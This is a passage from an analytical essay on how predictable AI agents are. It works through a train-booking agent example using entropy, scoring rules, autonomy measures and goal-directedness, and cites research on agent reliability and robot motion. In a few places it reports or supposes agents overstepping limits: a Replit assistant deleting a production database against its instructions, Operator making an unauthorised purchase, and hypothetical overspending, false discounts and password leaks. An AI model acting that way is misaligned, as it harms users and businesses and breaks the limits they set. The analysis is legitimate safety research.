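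A common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An observer who gives a 90% chance that the agent will buy a ticket gets a penalty of 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so observers minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Even perfect knowledge may not reduce the penalty to zero. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, an observer who knows this still has an average penalty of 0.21.

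Researchers call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from randomness in the thing itself, as with the coin, and epistemic when it comes from too few observations. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, found that people are not good at noticing the randomness. In an experiment with 200 participants, they varied how randomly a text classifier behaved and whether it gave explanations. The explanations changed how predictable the classifier seemed, but not how accurately people predicted it. More randomness made the predictions worse without making the classifier seem less predictable. Still, people who felt more able to predict the classifier tended to do so more accurately. Such impressions may be a worse guide to an agent that takes twenty steps than to a classifier that produces one label at a time.

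The forecaster can also be the agent itself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. If the booking agent reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred requests, it should complete about eighty of them. The stated confidence can help a user decide whether to check a booking, but not predict which train the agent will choose.

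### Forecasting from the instruction and from the goal

An observer who knows the instruction may still not know the agent's goal. Suppose the booking agent tends to choose the lowest fare, and its search also returns a £38 ticket on the last train of the evening. Someone who has read the instruction and seen the calendar would wrongly forecast the £71 morning train. An observer who knew the agent's actual goal could forecast the £38 purchase from the same search results.

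Rabanser and colleagues mention two incidents in which instructions were a poor guide to behaviour. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, although its instructions forbade this. Operator, an OpenAI agent, made an unauthorised purchase without getting the user's confirmation. We can't tell from either incident what the agent's goal was. The Replit assistant might have been pursuing something other than what it had been told to do, or it might have been pursuing the right result and misjudged how to get there. In the second case, an observer would have needed to know both its goal and what mistakes it was prone to in order to predict the deletion.

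A goal improves a forecast only if the observer settles on it before the agent acts, for instance from earlier bookings or from knowledge of the agent's training. Choosing the goal afterwards can make it look more useful for prediction than it is. Once the agent has bought the £38 ticket, anyone can say that its goal was the lowest fare, but they could also have explained the £94 ticket by saying that its goal was the fastest journey. When researchers measure goal-directedness, they try to capture how much a goal settled on beforehand improves the forecast.

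### Outcome, means and limits

A user may want to predict the outcome (whether the agent will get the ticket), the means (how it will get it), or the limits (whether it will stay within what the user authorised). A user could be nearly certain that the agent will buy a suitable ticket without knowing whether it will look at the calendar first. With a simple script that always performs the same steps in the same order, the means are certain, but the outcome still depends on whether the train is sold out.

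Rabanser and colleagues therefore use separate measures for outcomes, paths and limits. They run an agent several times on the same task and measure how consistently it succeeds. They also compare which types of action it takes in each run, how often, and in what order. To see whether it stays within limits, they check each run against a list of constraints, such as not exposing personal data. They note that varying paths make an agent harder to audit, although the variation may be welcome in open-ended creative work.

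Information theory provides a common unit for the uncertainty in all three forecasts. Let A be the sequence of actions that the agent takes, and p(a) the probability of a particular sequence a. The entropy of A is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. For an observer who knows the goal G, the tools T and the situation E, which here includes the instruction, the relevant quantity is the conditional entropy:

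H(A | G, T, E) = −Σ p(g, t, e) Σ p(a | g, t, e) log₂ p(a | g, t, e).

The inner sum is the uncertainty that remains for one combination of goal, tools and situation, and the outer sum averages it over all combinations. Extra knowledge cannot increase uncertainty on average, so H(A | G, T, E) is never larger than H(A). The difference measures how much the knowledge helps with prediction.

Suppose that, for one request, the booking agent checks the calendar before searching for trains in half its runs and searches first in the other half. In every run, it then tries to buy the £71 ticket. The two action patterns are equally likely, so the observer has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty. The developer adds a tool that looks up coach fares and another that checks the weather. If the agent uses each new tool in half its runs, independently and always at the same stage, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally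 likely patterns, and the uncertainty rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The user may not notice any of this. If the agent still completes the booking in 99% of runs, the uncertainty about the outcome is

−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits.

An agent's means can be quite unpredictable while the outcome is almost certain. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) similarly does not treat high entropy as a fault in itself. An agent that follows many different paths through a task may have a useful range of strategies, though this becomes a problem if the results are unstable. An agent that spreads its activity over many tools may be exploring widely or failing to find the right one.

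The number of bits also depends on how finely one divides up behaviour. If the observer had to predict every word the language model generates, the booking agent would have far more than 3 bits of entropy. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) avoids this by calculating entropy over its agent's 17 possible next actions, which are 16 tool calls and a reply to the user. It takes the probabilities directly from the model. An observer without that access would have to estimate them from repeated runs.

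Conditional entropy is an average, so it can be low even if the agent is hard to predict in some situations. Suppose the agent follows a single pattern on 19 days out of 20, but on the remaining day, when there is a rail strike, it chooses among eight patterns at random. Its conditional entropy is only 3/20, or 0.15 bits, even though the user probably cares most about predicting the agent on the day of the strike.

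Entropy also describes an observer who already knows the right probabilities. If the observer forecasts p while the agent's actual probabilities are π, the average surprise, using the logarithmic score, is

−Σ π(a) log₂ p(a) = H(π) + D(π ‖ p),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for having the wrong probabilities. Someone who gives a 90% chance to one of two patterns that are in fact equally likely will have an average surprise of about 1.74 bits. One bit of this comes from the agent's variability, and the other 0.74 from the observer's error. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) uses the same split to compare language-model agents with a neural network that models human choices. The split is useful because the remedies differ. A better-informed observer can reduce the 0.74, but only a change to the agent or more specific information about each run can reduce the 1 bit.

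### Why low entropy is not safety

An agent can be predictable and still behave badly. One that claims a false student discount on every booking has zero entropy in that respect. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a system that always produces the worst possible result, which a forecaster could predict perfectly by always expecting failure. It therefore recommends looking for systems that are both good and predictable. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* likewise does not treat a fall in entropy after a faulty tool response as evidence that the agent is behaving correctly. The agent may have settled on checking the response again or on acting on bad information. The paper also records which action is most likely and how much probability goes to actions that change data.

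Rare breaches of limits make the problem worse. Suppose the booking agent spends more than the user authorised in 1 run in 1,000. The entropy of that event is only about 0.011 bits, a seventh of the entropy of whether the booking succeeds. By this measure, compliance with the spending limit is one of the most predictable things about the agent. Yet a company that runs it 10,000 times should expect about 10 breaches. An agent that overspent in 999 runs in 1,000 would also have an entropy of 0.011 bits, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which outcome is bad. The entropy is also the same whether the agent overspends by £5 or £5,000.

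Safety depends on how often violations happen and how bad they are. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging it in would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Expected severity is itself an average, so an operator worried about a single ruinous purchase would also want to know the worst plausible case.

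A developer can sometimes make an agent's limits predictable without making its choice of means more predictable. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) compares the randomness in an agent to the scheduler in an operating system, which may run tasks in a varying order within fixed constraints. Its examples of constraints include keeping tool spending within a budget, authenticating a customer before retrieving an order, and keeping the probability of an unsafe state below a chosen number. If the payment tool rejected any amount above £80, the booking agent could not use it to exceed that limit, whichever of the eight patterns it followed.

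Such a check only works for behaviour that its author thought to describe. In an example from Barke and Murali, a rule requires an agent to answer certain emails after reading them. An agent could read an email, leak a password and then send the reply without breaking the rule. One remedy is to allow only listed actions, but this restricts what the agent can do, and some combinations of those actions may still be harmful. The £80 cap, for instance, would not stop the booking agent from buying the wrong ticket for £71.

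### Foreseeing a particular act and a kind of act

The company with 10,000 bookings can predict that some of them will exceed the limit, but not which ones. If the runs are independent, it will see between 4 and 16 breaches about 96% of the time. For any single run, the best guess is still that the booking will stay within the limit. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* draws a related distinction between forecasts for a single instance and forecasts for a batch. Forecasts for single instances can be added up to give a forecast for the batch, but an accurate batch total does not show which instances will fail.

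A developer can foresee a kind of act without knowing how often it happens. A developer who gives an agent a payment tool can foresee unauthorised payments before any have occurred, but not that the agent will buy a £212 first-class ticket on 3 March. How foreseeable an act seems therefore depends on how one describes it. "The agent will pay for something the user did not want" is easy to foresee, and specific enough for the developer to add a confirmation step. "Something will go wrong" is even easier to foresee, but too vague for the developer to act on.

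The estimate of 4 to 16 breaches also assumes that runs fail independently. If the rail company redesigned its website and the agent misread the new prices in every run, it could commit hundreds of breaches in a day after months without one. An observer who knew only the past breach rate would not predict when this would happen or how many breaches there would be, though someone who knew how the agent read prices might have predicted the kind of failure.

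### Prediction in teams of people and machines

People who work alongside a machine need to predict it well enough to plan their own actions. Researchers who study such teams treat predictability as one of several requirements for cooperation. *How to make automated systems team players* named two requirements, observability and directability, and included seeing what the machine would do next under observability. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) later listed predictability separately.

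On their definitions, team members are observable if they make the relevant parts of their status and knowledge available to others. They are predictable if others can reasonably rely on their actions when planning. They are directable if they can influence what others do and be influenced in turn, through commands, suggestions or warnings. The booking agent is observable to its user if a screen shows which train it has selected, predictable if she can safely arrange a taxi for the likely arrival time, and directable if she can tell it to choose a later train.

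According to Johnson and colleagues, designers should aim for enough of each property to support the work, not for the maximum. Too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. A user who can see the proposed ticket and cancel it has less need to predict the agent's choice, if she has time to look. If the agent pays within a second of choosing, she has to rely on prediction.

### Predictable and legible motion

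Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" both for matching an observer's expectations and for letting the observer infer what the machine is trying to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that these two properties can conflict. They call motion predictable if it is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. When a robot reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, the predictable movement is a straight reach, but for much of the way it could be heading for either bottle. If the hand swings out away from the other bottle, an onlooker can tell sooner which one it will grasp, but someone who already knew the goal would not have expected that path.

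In the longer journal version, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model predictability by supposing that people expect the robot to take the path with the lowest cost, for example the shortest. They model legibility with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

Conditional predictability is how well we can predict the booking agent's actions from its goal, while legibility is how well we can infer its goal from its actions. When the agent searches for morning trains, it reveals little about whether it is trying to minimise the fare, since it might make the same search for several reasons. Its goal would be more legible if it sorted the results by price and went straight to the evening trains.

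To test the distinction, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person with their head out of view. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated how well it matched, from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher than the legible one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, with earlier correct answers scoring higher. They averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effects were small.

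A further experiment with the moving point tested how far a path should depart from what people expect. Moderate exaggeration made the goal clearer, but beyond a certain amount, more exaggeration did not help. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw an extremely exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the point was heading for neither object. Some unpredictability therefore helps to communicate a goal, but too much hides it. Legibility also seems to have practical value. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found that people worked more fluently with a robot whose movements made its intention clear.

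The predictability result was clear for the moving point but did not hold for every character. For the person, the article reports support but prints a p-value of 0.28, which is either a misprint or too high to be significant. With HERB, participants found the legible path at least as predictable as the straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. All five knew the robot's goal and could see its arm, but they disagreed about which way of moving would be efficient.

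## Does more autonomy make an agent less predictable?

HERB followed paths the researchers had worked out in advance for their videos, so it had almost no autonomy in any of the senses discussed so far. Still, five people who knew its goal disagreed about how it would move. This is a problem for the common assumption that unpredictability comes from autonomy. Reed and colleagues apply that assumption to current AI agents, arguing that because the user leaves the choice of means to the agent, what it does in pursuit of its goal "can be unexpected and unpredictable".

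The claim that autonomy makes an agent less predictable could be conceptual, meaning that an agent would not count as autonomous if others could forecast what it does. It could also be causal, meaning that giving an agent more autonomy tends to make it harder to forecast. Reed and colleagues make the causal claim, but one of their own comparisons counts against it. They think an AI agent is less predictable than a human employee because it does not reach decisions the way people do and may tolerate risks its user would not. Yet an employee usually has at least as much autonomy as the agent, so if she is easier to predict, this is presumably because employers are familiar with how people think.

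### Determinism, randomness and autonomy

Boden argued that a deterministic process can be unpredictable. She was answering the assumption that AI makes behaviour deterministic and therefore predictable, which she thought was why many people find it threatening. Some deterministic processes can be predicted without working through every step, as when an astronomer calculates the date of an eclipse a century from now. But some equations have no solution that gives a later state directly, and the only way to find out what they imply is to run the process. Boden suggested that the same is true of many human choices, so a person may not know what she will decide until she has decided.

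Chaotic processes, which Boden also mentions, are hard to predict because small errors grow quickly. One such process starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). The process is deterministic, but a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average. An error of one part in a million therefore makes the forecast useless after about twenty steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

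Even if the only way to learn what a process will do is to run it, someone who can run a copy first can predict the result. An engineer could switch off the randomness in the booking agent's language model, give a copy the same fares and calendar, and see which ticket it buys. This method has limits, since Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. This doesn't matter for a booking agent that always stops after at most fifty tool requests, because the engineer can run it to the end. In practice, the engineer is more likely to be limited by a lack of time or by not knowing what fares the railway's website will show on the day.

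These obstacles have little to do with autonomy. Many programs calculate a checksum, a short code that changes completely if a single letter of a file changes. Nobody knows how to predict a good checksum without calculating it, but the program that calculates it has almost no autonomy.

Boden describes a less trivial case, a graphics program by Karl Sims that shows twenty images at a time. A person picks one or two, and the program makes random changes to the instructions behind them to produce the next twenty. Sims could read the instructions for any image, but he couldn't always say why they produced it, and often he couldn't alter them to get a particular effect. Boden attributes this partly to the number of changes the program makes at once. The program has very little independence from supervision, since a person approves every generation of images, but even Sims cannot predict the results.

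Randomness does not make a system autonomous. A device that chooses its actions by tossing a coin has little autonomy on Boden's three dimensions, since neither its past nor its present situation affects its choice, and it cannot revise how it chooses. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, nonetheless made randomness part of the definition of autonomy. He built a program that moved between computers on a network and collected the names of logged-in users. One component chose a route by fixed rules. Another then decided at random whether to keep that choice, jump to a random machine or stop. Sanchis argued that without the random component the agent would be a simple program, and that this component prevented anyone from commanding it. He also said that an agent with only the random component would lack rationality and so would not be autonomous.

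Sanchis's random component makes the agent harder to control, but it probably doesn't give the agent more control over itself. If a human assistant rolled a die each morning and ignored her boss whenever it came up six, she would be less predictable to her boss, but the die would determine when she obeyed. An assistant who always refused to book first-class travel would be just as free of her boss's command on that point, yet her refusals would be easy to predict.

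### Measuring autonomy in bits

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues proposed a way to separate self-direction from randomness in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008). Their idea is that the environment does not fix an autonomous system's next state, but the system's own past does. Let Sₙ be the state of the system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. The measure is

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ).

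Here I is conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing Sₙ reduces uncertainty about Sₙ₊₁ for someone who already knows the listed states of the environment. The number m sets how far back that knowledge goes. With m = 0, one can write the measure as I(S′; S | E), where S′ is the next state, and expand it into a difference of two entropies:

I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E).

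Suppose the environment is a fair coin tossed at every step, and three systems each have one bit of state. The first copies the environment's coin. The second starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and switches its state at every step, ignoring the environment. The third ignores both the environment and its own state, and tosses a separate coin.

| System | Uncertainty if one sees only the environment, H(S′ \| E) | Uncertainty if one also sees the system's state, H(S′ \| S, E) | Autonomy, I(S′; S \| E) |
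|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the environment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Flips its own state | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The flipping bit gets the highest score, and anyone who can see its present state can predict it perfectly. Nobody can predict the coin-tosser, but it scores zero. The copier also scores zero, and anyone who can see the environment can predict it perfectly. So on this measure, neither autonomy nor unpredictability implies the other.

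The table also suggests why people associate the two. Rearranging the formula gives

H(S′ | E) = I(S′; S | E) + H(S′ | S, E).

An observer who sees only the environment is uncertain for two reasons, the system's autonomy and its randomness, and cannot tell the flipping bit from the coin-tosser. If the observer also sees the system's state, the uncertainty due to autonomy disappears and only the uncertainty due to randomness remains. *Hybrid Life* (2022) sums up one proposal of this type as "the more self-predictability, the more agency".

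Suppose the booking agent keeps a memory between tasks and has recorded that its user once missed a tight connection at Doncaster. It now rejects a cheap ticket with a six-minute change there. This will surprise a colleague who sees only the request and the fares, but not someone who has read the memory. Reed and colleagues call the shift in an agent's behaviour as its interactions accumulate "runtime behavioural drift". An observer who kept up with the agent's records could predict some of this drift, though inferring the agent's next action from a long record would still take some work.

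### When the system and its environment affect each other

Bertschinger and colleagues call their measure tentative and say it works well when the system cannot influence its environment. The measure can give misleading results when the system does influence its environment. Suppose the flipping bit controls a lamp that always shows the bit's previous state. Because the bit alternates, its previous state is also its next one, so anyone who sees the lamp can predict the bit. The measure falls to zero even though the bit still determines everything that happens. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave the environment out and use A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), which restores the bit's score of 1.

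But a measure that leaves out the environment can attribute the environment's regularity to the system. If a bit copies an environment that alternates between day and night, its past predicts its future perfectly and A* is 1, even though the environment determines the bit's state. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) rejects mutual information for a related purpose because it can fail to distinguish causation from co-occurrence. Bertschinger and colleagues offer a causal version of their measure for cases where the structure of the interaction is known.

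Even the causal version is problematic when the system and its environment determine the next state only in combination. Suppose a bit flips when the environment is 1 and stays the same when it is 0. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives this rule, known as XOR, as the standard example. An observer who sees only the bit's current state, or only the environment, learns nothing about the bit's next state. I(S′; S | E) is 1 bit, the same as for the flipping bit, but A* is zero.

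*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) separates the information that only the system's state provides from the information that appears when that state is combined with the environment's. The flipping bit's score consists entirely of the first kind, and the XOR bit's entirely of the second. The researchers applied this method to agents that learned by trial and error, some collecting food on a five-by-five grid and others repeating a sequence of actions from memory. Some of the components correlated strongly with an agent's reward and with its behaviour when the researchers disturbed its observations. A forecaster could use such an analysis to decide whether to look more closely at an agent's memory or its inputs.

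The score also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Krakauer and colleagues show that moving part of the environment into the system cannot lower either measure. For example, counting the user's calendar as part of the booking agent might raise the agent's score, even though the agent would buy the same tickets.

### Evolved agents and the objection from clocks

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared measures of autonomy on small artificial agents with at most four internal units. The agents evolved in simulation to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. The symbols' meanings were fixed in one version of the task but changed from trial to trial in two others, so that an agent would benefit from working them out and remembering them. Of 150 evolution runs, 97 produced an agent that could complete every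 path.

Albantakis calculated a version of Bertschinger's measure using each agent's last four sensor readings in place of the environment. Agents scored close to 0 bits when the symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit when they did not. The extra bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means left. All the agents were deterministic, so H(S′ | S, E) was zero and their autonomy score equaled the uncertainty of an observer who saw only the sensors. Such an observer would have found the agents with memory less predictable, but would have had no uncertainty if they could also have read the agents' internal states.

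Agents that evolved for the same task scored nearly the same on this measure, however they were built. Albantakis also calculated a causal version by putting each agent into every possible state, and those scores varied considerably. She concludes that two systems can behave the same way and still differ widely in autonomy. If so, an observer who predicts them from their outward behaviour will do equally well with both, and a difference in autonomy need not make them differ in predictability. Someone who thinks autonomy is a matter of behaviour would reject the causal measure, but would then have little reason to call one of the two systems more autonomous.

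Albantakis also warns against conditioning on too long a history. An agent's memory of its surroundings comes from what it has sensed, so an observer who knows everything the agent has ever sensed may be able to work out what it remembers. The measure may then pick up only noise from inside the system. The flipping bit is a simple case, because its whole score comes from the fact that nothing in the environment reveals whether it started at 0 or 1.

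A more obvious objection is that the flipping bit is a clock. *Time as it could Be measured in Artificial Living Systems* (2017) models similar minimal clocks, which have two states, "up" and "down", and get no information from the environment except the ticks. A digital clock that shows 1,440 different times a day would score log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5 bits, roughly ten times as much as Albantakis's agents with memory. A switch that nobody touches also scores 1 bit if it is equally likely to be on or off, since its present state fixes its next one.

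One possible fix is to require that the system also carry information about its environment. Krakauer and colleagues discuss such a quantity, A* − A, which is high when a system has information about its environment but doesn't need to take in any more to determine its next state. The flipping bit scores zero in a random environment, but it would score one bit if the environment alternated between day and night and the bit flipped in step. The requirement would therefore still admit a clock that is synchronized with its environment.

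A high score is therefore not enough for autonomy in the senses that interest Boden or Kant. Someone who assumes that autonomy makes agents less predictable could reply that the flipping bit is predictable because it isn't really autonomous. That is fair, but they would still have to say which other ingredient of autonomy makes an agent less predictable. In *Autonomy: What is it?* (2008), which introduced the journal issue where the measure appeared, Boden warned readers not to expect all the issue's accounts of autonomy to be equivalent, or even consistent. The effect of autonomy on predictability also depends on which sense is meant.

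### Freedom over means

Executive autonomy usually makes an agent's means harder to predict, since the agent has more than one way to proceed. It may make the outcome easier to predict for the same reason. Suppose a simple script tries to buy a ticket for one particular morning train, which is sold out on one day in five. An observer who doesn't know whether seats are left has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the script will succeed. If a booking agent can try other trains and succeeds on 98% of days, the observer's uncertainty about the outcome falls to about 0.14 bits, but it is harder to predict which train the user will be on.

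More freedom does not always make an agent's choice of means less predictable, because the agent may not use all its options equally often. If one train is clearly better than the rest, a competent agent will choose it every time, while a less competent one may pick different trains on different days. Similarly, when a chess position has only one good move, a beginner's reply is harder to guess than a grandmaster's.

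Executive autonomy is most likely to cause trouble by leading an agent to break limits on what it may do. A script follows fixed steps, so a careful reader can check in advance whether it will break any rules. An agent that is free to look for other methods may find one that the user would have forbidden if she had thought of it. Reed and colleagues worry mainly about such actions, which the user neither wanted nor expected.

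### Acting without a supervisor

Removing the step in which the user approves a purchase can make the outcome less predictable without changing the agent's policy. Suppose the agent selects an unsuitable ticket in 5% of runs, and the user used to notice four out of five of these and choose a better one. Without the approval step, unsuitable purchases rise from 1% of runs to 5%, and an observer's uncertainty about whether a purchase will be suitable rises from 0.08 to 0.29 bits. The agent selects the same tickets as before, but the combination of agent and user is less predictable because the user no longer corrects the agent's choices.

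A supervisor can also be less predictable than the agent. For example, an agent might always select the cheapest morning train, while the user rejects it whenever she feels like starting later. A colleague could predict her arrival time better if she let the agent's choice stand. Her vetoes may still be good decisions, so the gain in predictability isn't a reason to remove them.

Removing supervision can affect the agent's behaviour indirectly, because its policy responds to the whole history of a task, and that history will no longer contain the user's corrections. If early in the task the agent misreads a Friday meeting as Thursday's, it may go on to book a hotel for the wrong night. An observer who knows the policy could in principle foresee this, but would have to predict the agent's mistakes as well as its intended steps. How quickly such mistakes accumulate over long runs is an empirical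 question.

### Goals of its own

Motivational autonomy poses a different problem, since the agent can abandon the goal on which the observer based the forecast. Suppose an observer gives a 99.9% chance that the agent will buy a ticket to Leeds, because that is its goal. If the agent has dropped that goal for another and doesn't buy the ticket, the observer's surprise is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Better information about the agent's tools would not have helped much, because the observer was wrong about the goal.

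An observer who knows that the goal might change can allow for it. Conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains once one knows certain facts, obeys the inequality

H(A | T, E) ≤ H(A | G, T, E) + H(G | T, E),

where A is what the agent does, G its goal, T its tools and E its situation. Not knowing the goal therefore adds at most as much uncertainty as there is about the goal itself. If the agent might equally well be seeking the lowest fare, the fastest journey or the fewest changes, this is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The calculation assumes that the observer can list the possible goals. An agent that generates new ones may arrive at a goal that nobody put on the list, and then the inequality gives no practical protection.

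An agent without goals of its own is predictable only to someone who knows its orders. A perfectly obedient assistant will book a train for one boss and forge an expense claim for another, so an observer who doesn't know who is instructing her can predict little of what she will do. An assistant who cares about honesty for her own reasons will refuse the forgery whoever asks. Motivational autonomy, or having goals of one's own, makes an agent harder to predict when those goals are hidden or liable to change, but can make it easier to predict when they are stable and well known.

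### Tools as a separate cause

Reed and colleagues include the use of tools and other AI systems among the features that distinguish agentic AI from systems that only generate text. Agents with a lot of freedom therefore often also have a lot of tools, and people can easily blame the freedom for uncertainty that comes from the tools. For example, adding the coach-fare and weather tools raised the uncertainty about the booking agent's means from 1 bit to 3 bits, although its goal and supervision stayed the same.

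Tools can also make behaviour less predictable without offering the agent any choice. A script that buys whatever train ticket is cheapest at noon has almost no executive autonomy, but its purchases depend on live fares, so nobody can say in the morning which train it will choose. If the tool is another AI agent, an observer also has to predict that agent's policy, which may belong to a different company. Reed and colleagues mention the risk that an agent will recruit untrustworthy sub-agents.

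Other tools reduce uncertainty. A timetable, for example, lets the booking agent look up departure times. Its language model would otherwise have to guess them from its training text, and the guesses might vary from run to run.

A developer could separate these causes by testing four versions of the booking system. Two would follow a fixed script, one with a few tools and the other with many, and two would choose their own steps with the same sets of tools. If having more tools made both the scripted and unscripted versions harder to predict, taking away the agent's freedom would help little, and restricting its tools would help more.

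## Does knowing an agent's goal tell us what it will do?

An observer who has worked out the booking agent's goal still needs a way to predict its actions from that goal. We make this kind of prediction about people all the time. If a colleague in London wants to be at a meeting in Leeds at eleven, we expect her to be on a train by half past eight, though we know nothing about what is happening in her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method of prediction the "intentional stance" and thought it worked for many things besides people.

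### The intentional stance

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as rational. The observer ascribes to it the beliefs and goals that something in its position would have, works out what it should do given them, and predicts that it will do that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Dennett's example of a chess program. Supposing that the program "wants" to protect its queen, or "believes" that a bishop is under threat, is a more practical way to predict its next move than studying its code.

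A forecaster can use the stance and leave open whether the program really wants anything. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful enough, its usefulness is good evidence that the system is an intentional agent.

The stance relies on beliefs as much as on goals. If the booking agent misreads 18.40 as 08.40, an observer who predicts its behaviour from its goal and the real timetable will be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that beliefs are harder to ascribe to language models than to people or animals, because a change in context easily alters a model's beliefs and because models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

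Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such ascriptions predict anything. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: judging whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, often stating how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, a rational agent will order the test whenever it thinks the chance of disease is above a third.

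Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers to some of the questions to estimate its degree of belief in each case as a single number, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the most capable models, the method also worked for ways of posing the decision, and for whole settings, that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it.

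This is good evidence that belief is a useful idea for predicting what capable models will do, at least when they are uncertain about one yes-or-no fact. It is weaker evidence about goals, because in many of the questions the researchers told the model what to care about.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

A common objection to predicting from goals is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose the booking agent buys a £71 ticket to Leeds on Monday, a £94 ticket to Leeds on Tuesday and a ticket to Hull on Wednesday, all for the same request. An observer can define a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this series of purchases and 0 to everything else, and the agent will turn out to have maximised it perfectly. The same trick works for any policy f that does not involve chance:

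U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one that f would choose, and 0 otherwise.

This function only restates the agent's behaviour as a goal, so an observer can't use it to predict what the agent will buy on Thursday without already knowing f.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proved a related result in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). When an agent may care about which act it performs, as well as about what follows, infinitely many sets of desires would make any given available act the uniquely rational choice. So knowing that an agent is pursuing some goal, without knowing which, does not rule out any of the acts available to it.

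But a claim about a particular goal can rule out a lot. For example, the claim that an agent buys the cheapest ticket to Leeds is false if it buys a more expensive one. The objection therefore applies to observers who choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, or who allow any goal. To avoid it, they need some prior idea of which goals are likely. This is easy for a chess program, since its makers wrote it to win at chess, but much harder for a large neural network, whose likely goals may be what the observer is trying to find out.

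### Scoring a goal by its predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is meant to address this objection. On this measure, an agent is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising that function.

To calculate the measure, an observer first chooses a utility function U, defined over outcomes such as the fare the user pays. The observer then finds the most random policy for each average utility that a policy could achieve. This policy is a forecast of the agent's behavior that assumes nothing about the agent except its average utility. Suppose there are four tickets, and U counts only whether the agent finds the cheapest. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the most random policy gives each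 of the other three tickets a 10% chance. Because there is a policy for every achievable level of success, an agent does not have to be perfect to count as pursuing the goal.

Finally, the observer checks how well each of these policies predicts the agent, compares it with uniform guessing, and keeps the best result:

MEG = max_π̂ E_π[ Σ ( log₂ π̂(d | s) − log₂(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the agent's actual policy, π̂ is one of the least committed policies, d is what the agent chooses in situation s, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.

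Suppose the booking agent always faces two tickets and picks the cheaper one 90% of the time. Let U be 1 for the cheaper ticket and 0 for the dearer one. The least committed policy with success rate q simply picks the cheaper ticket with probability q, so its score is

0.9 log₂ q + 0.1 log₂(1 − q) + 1.

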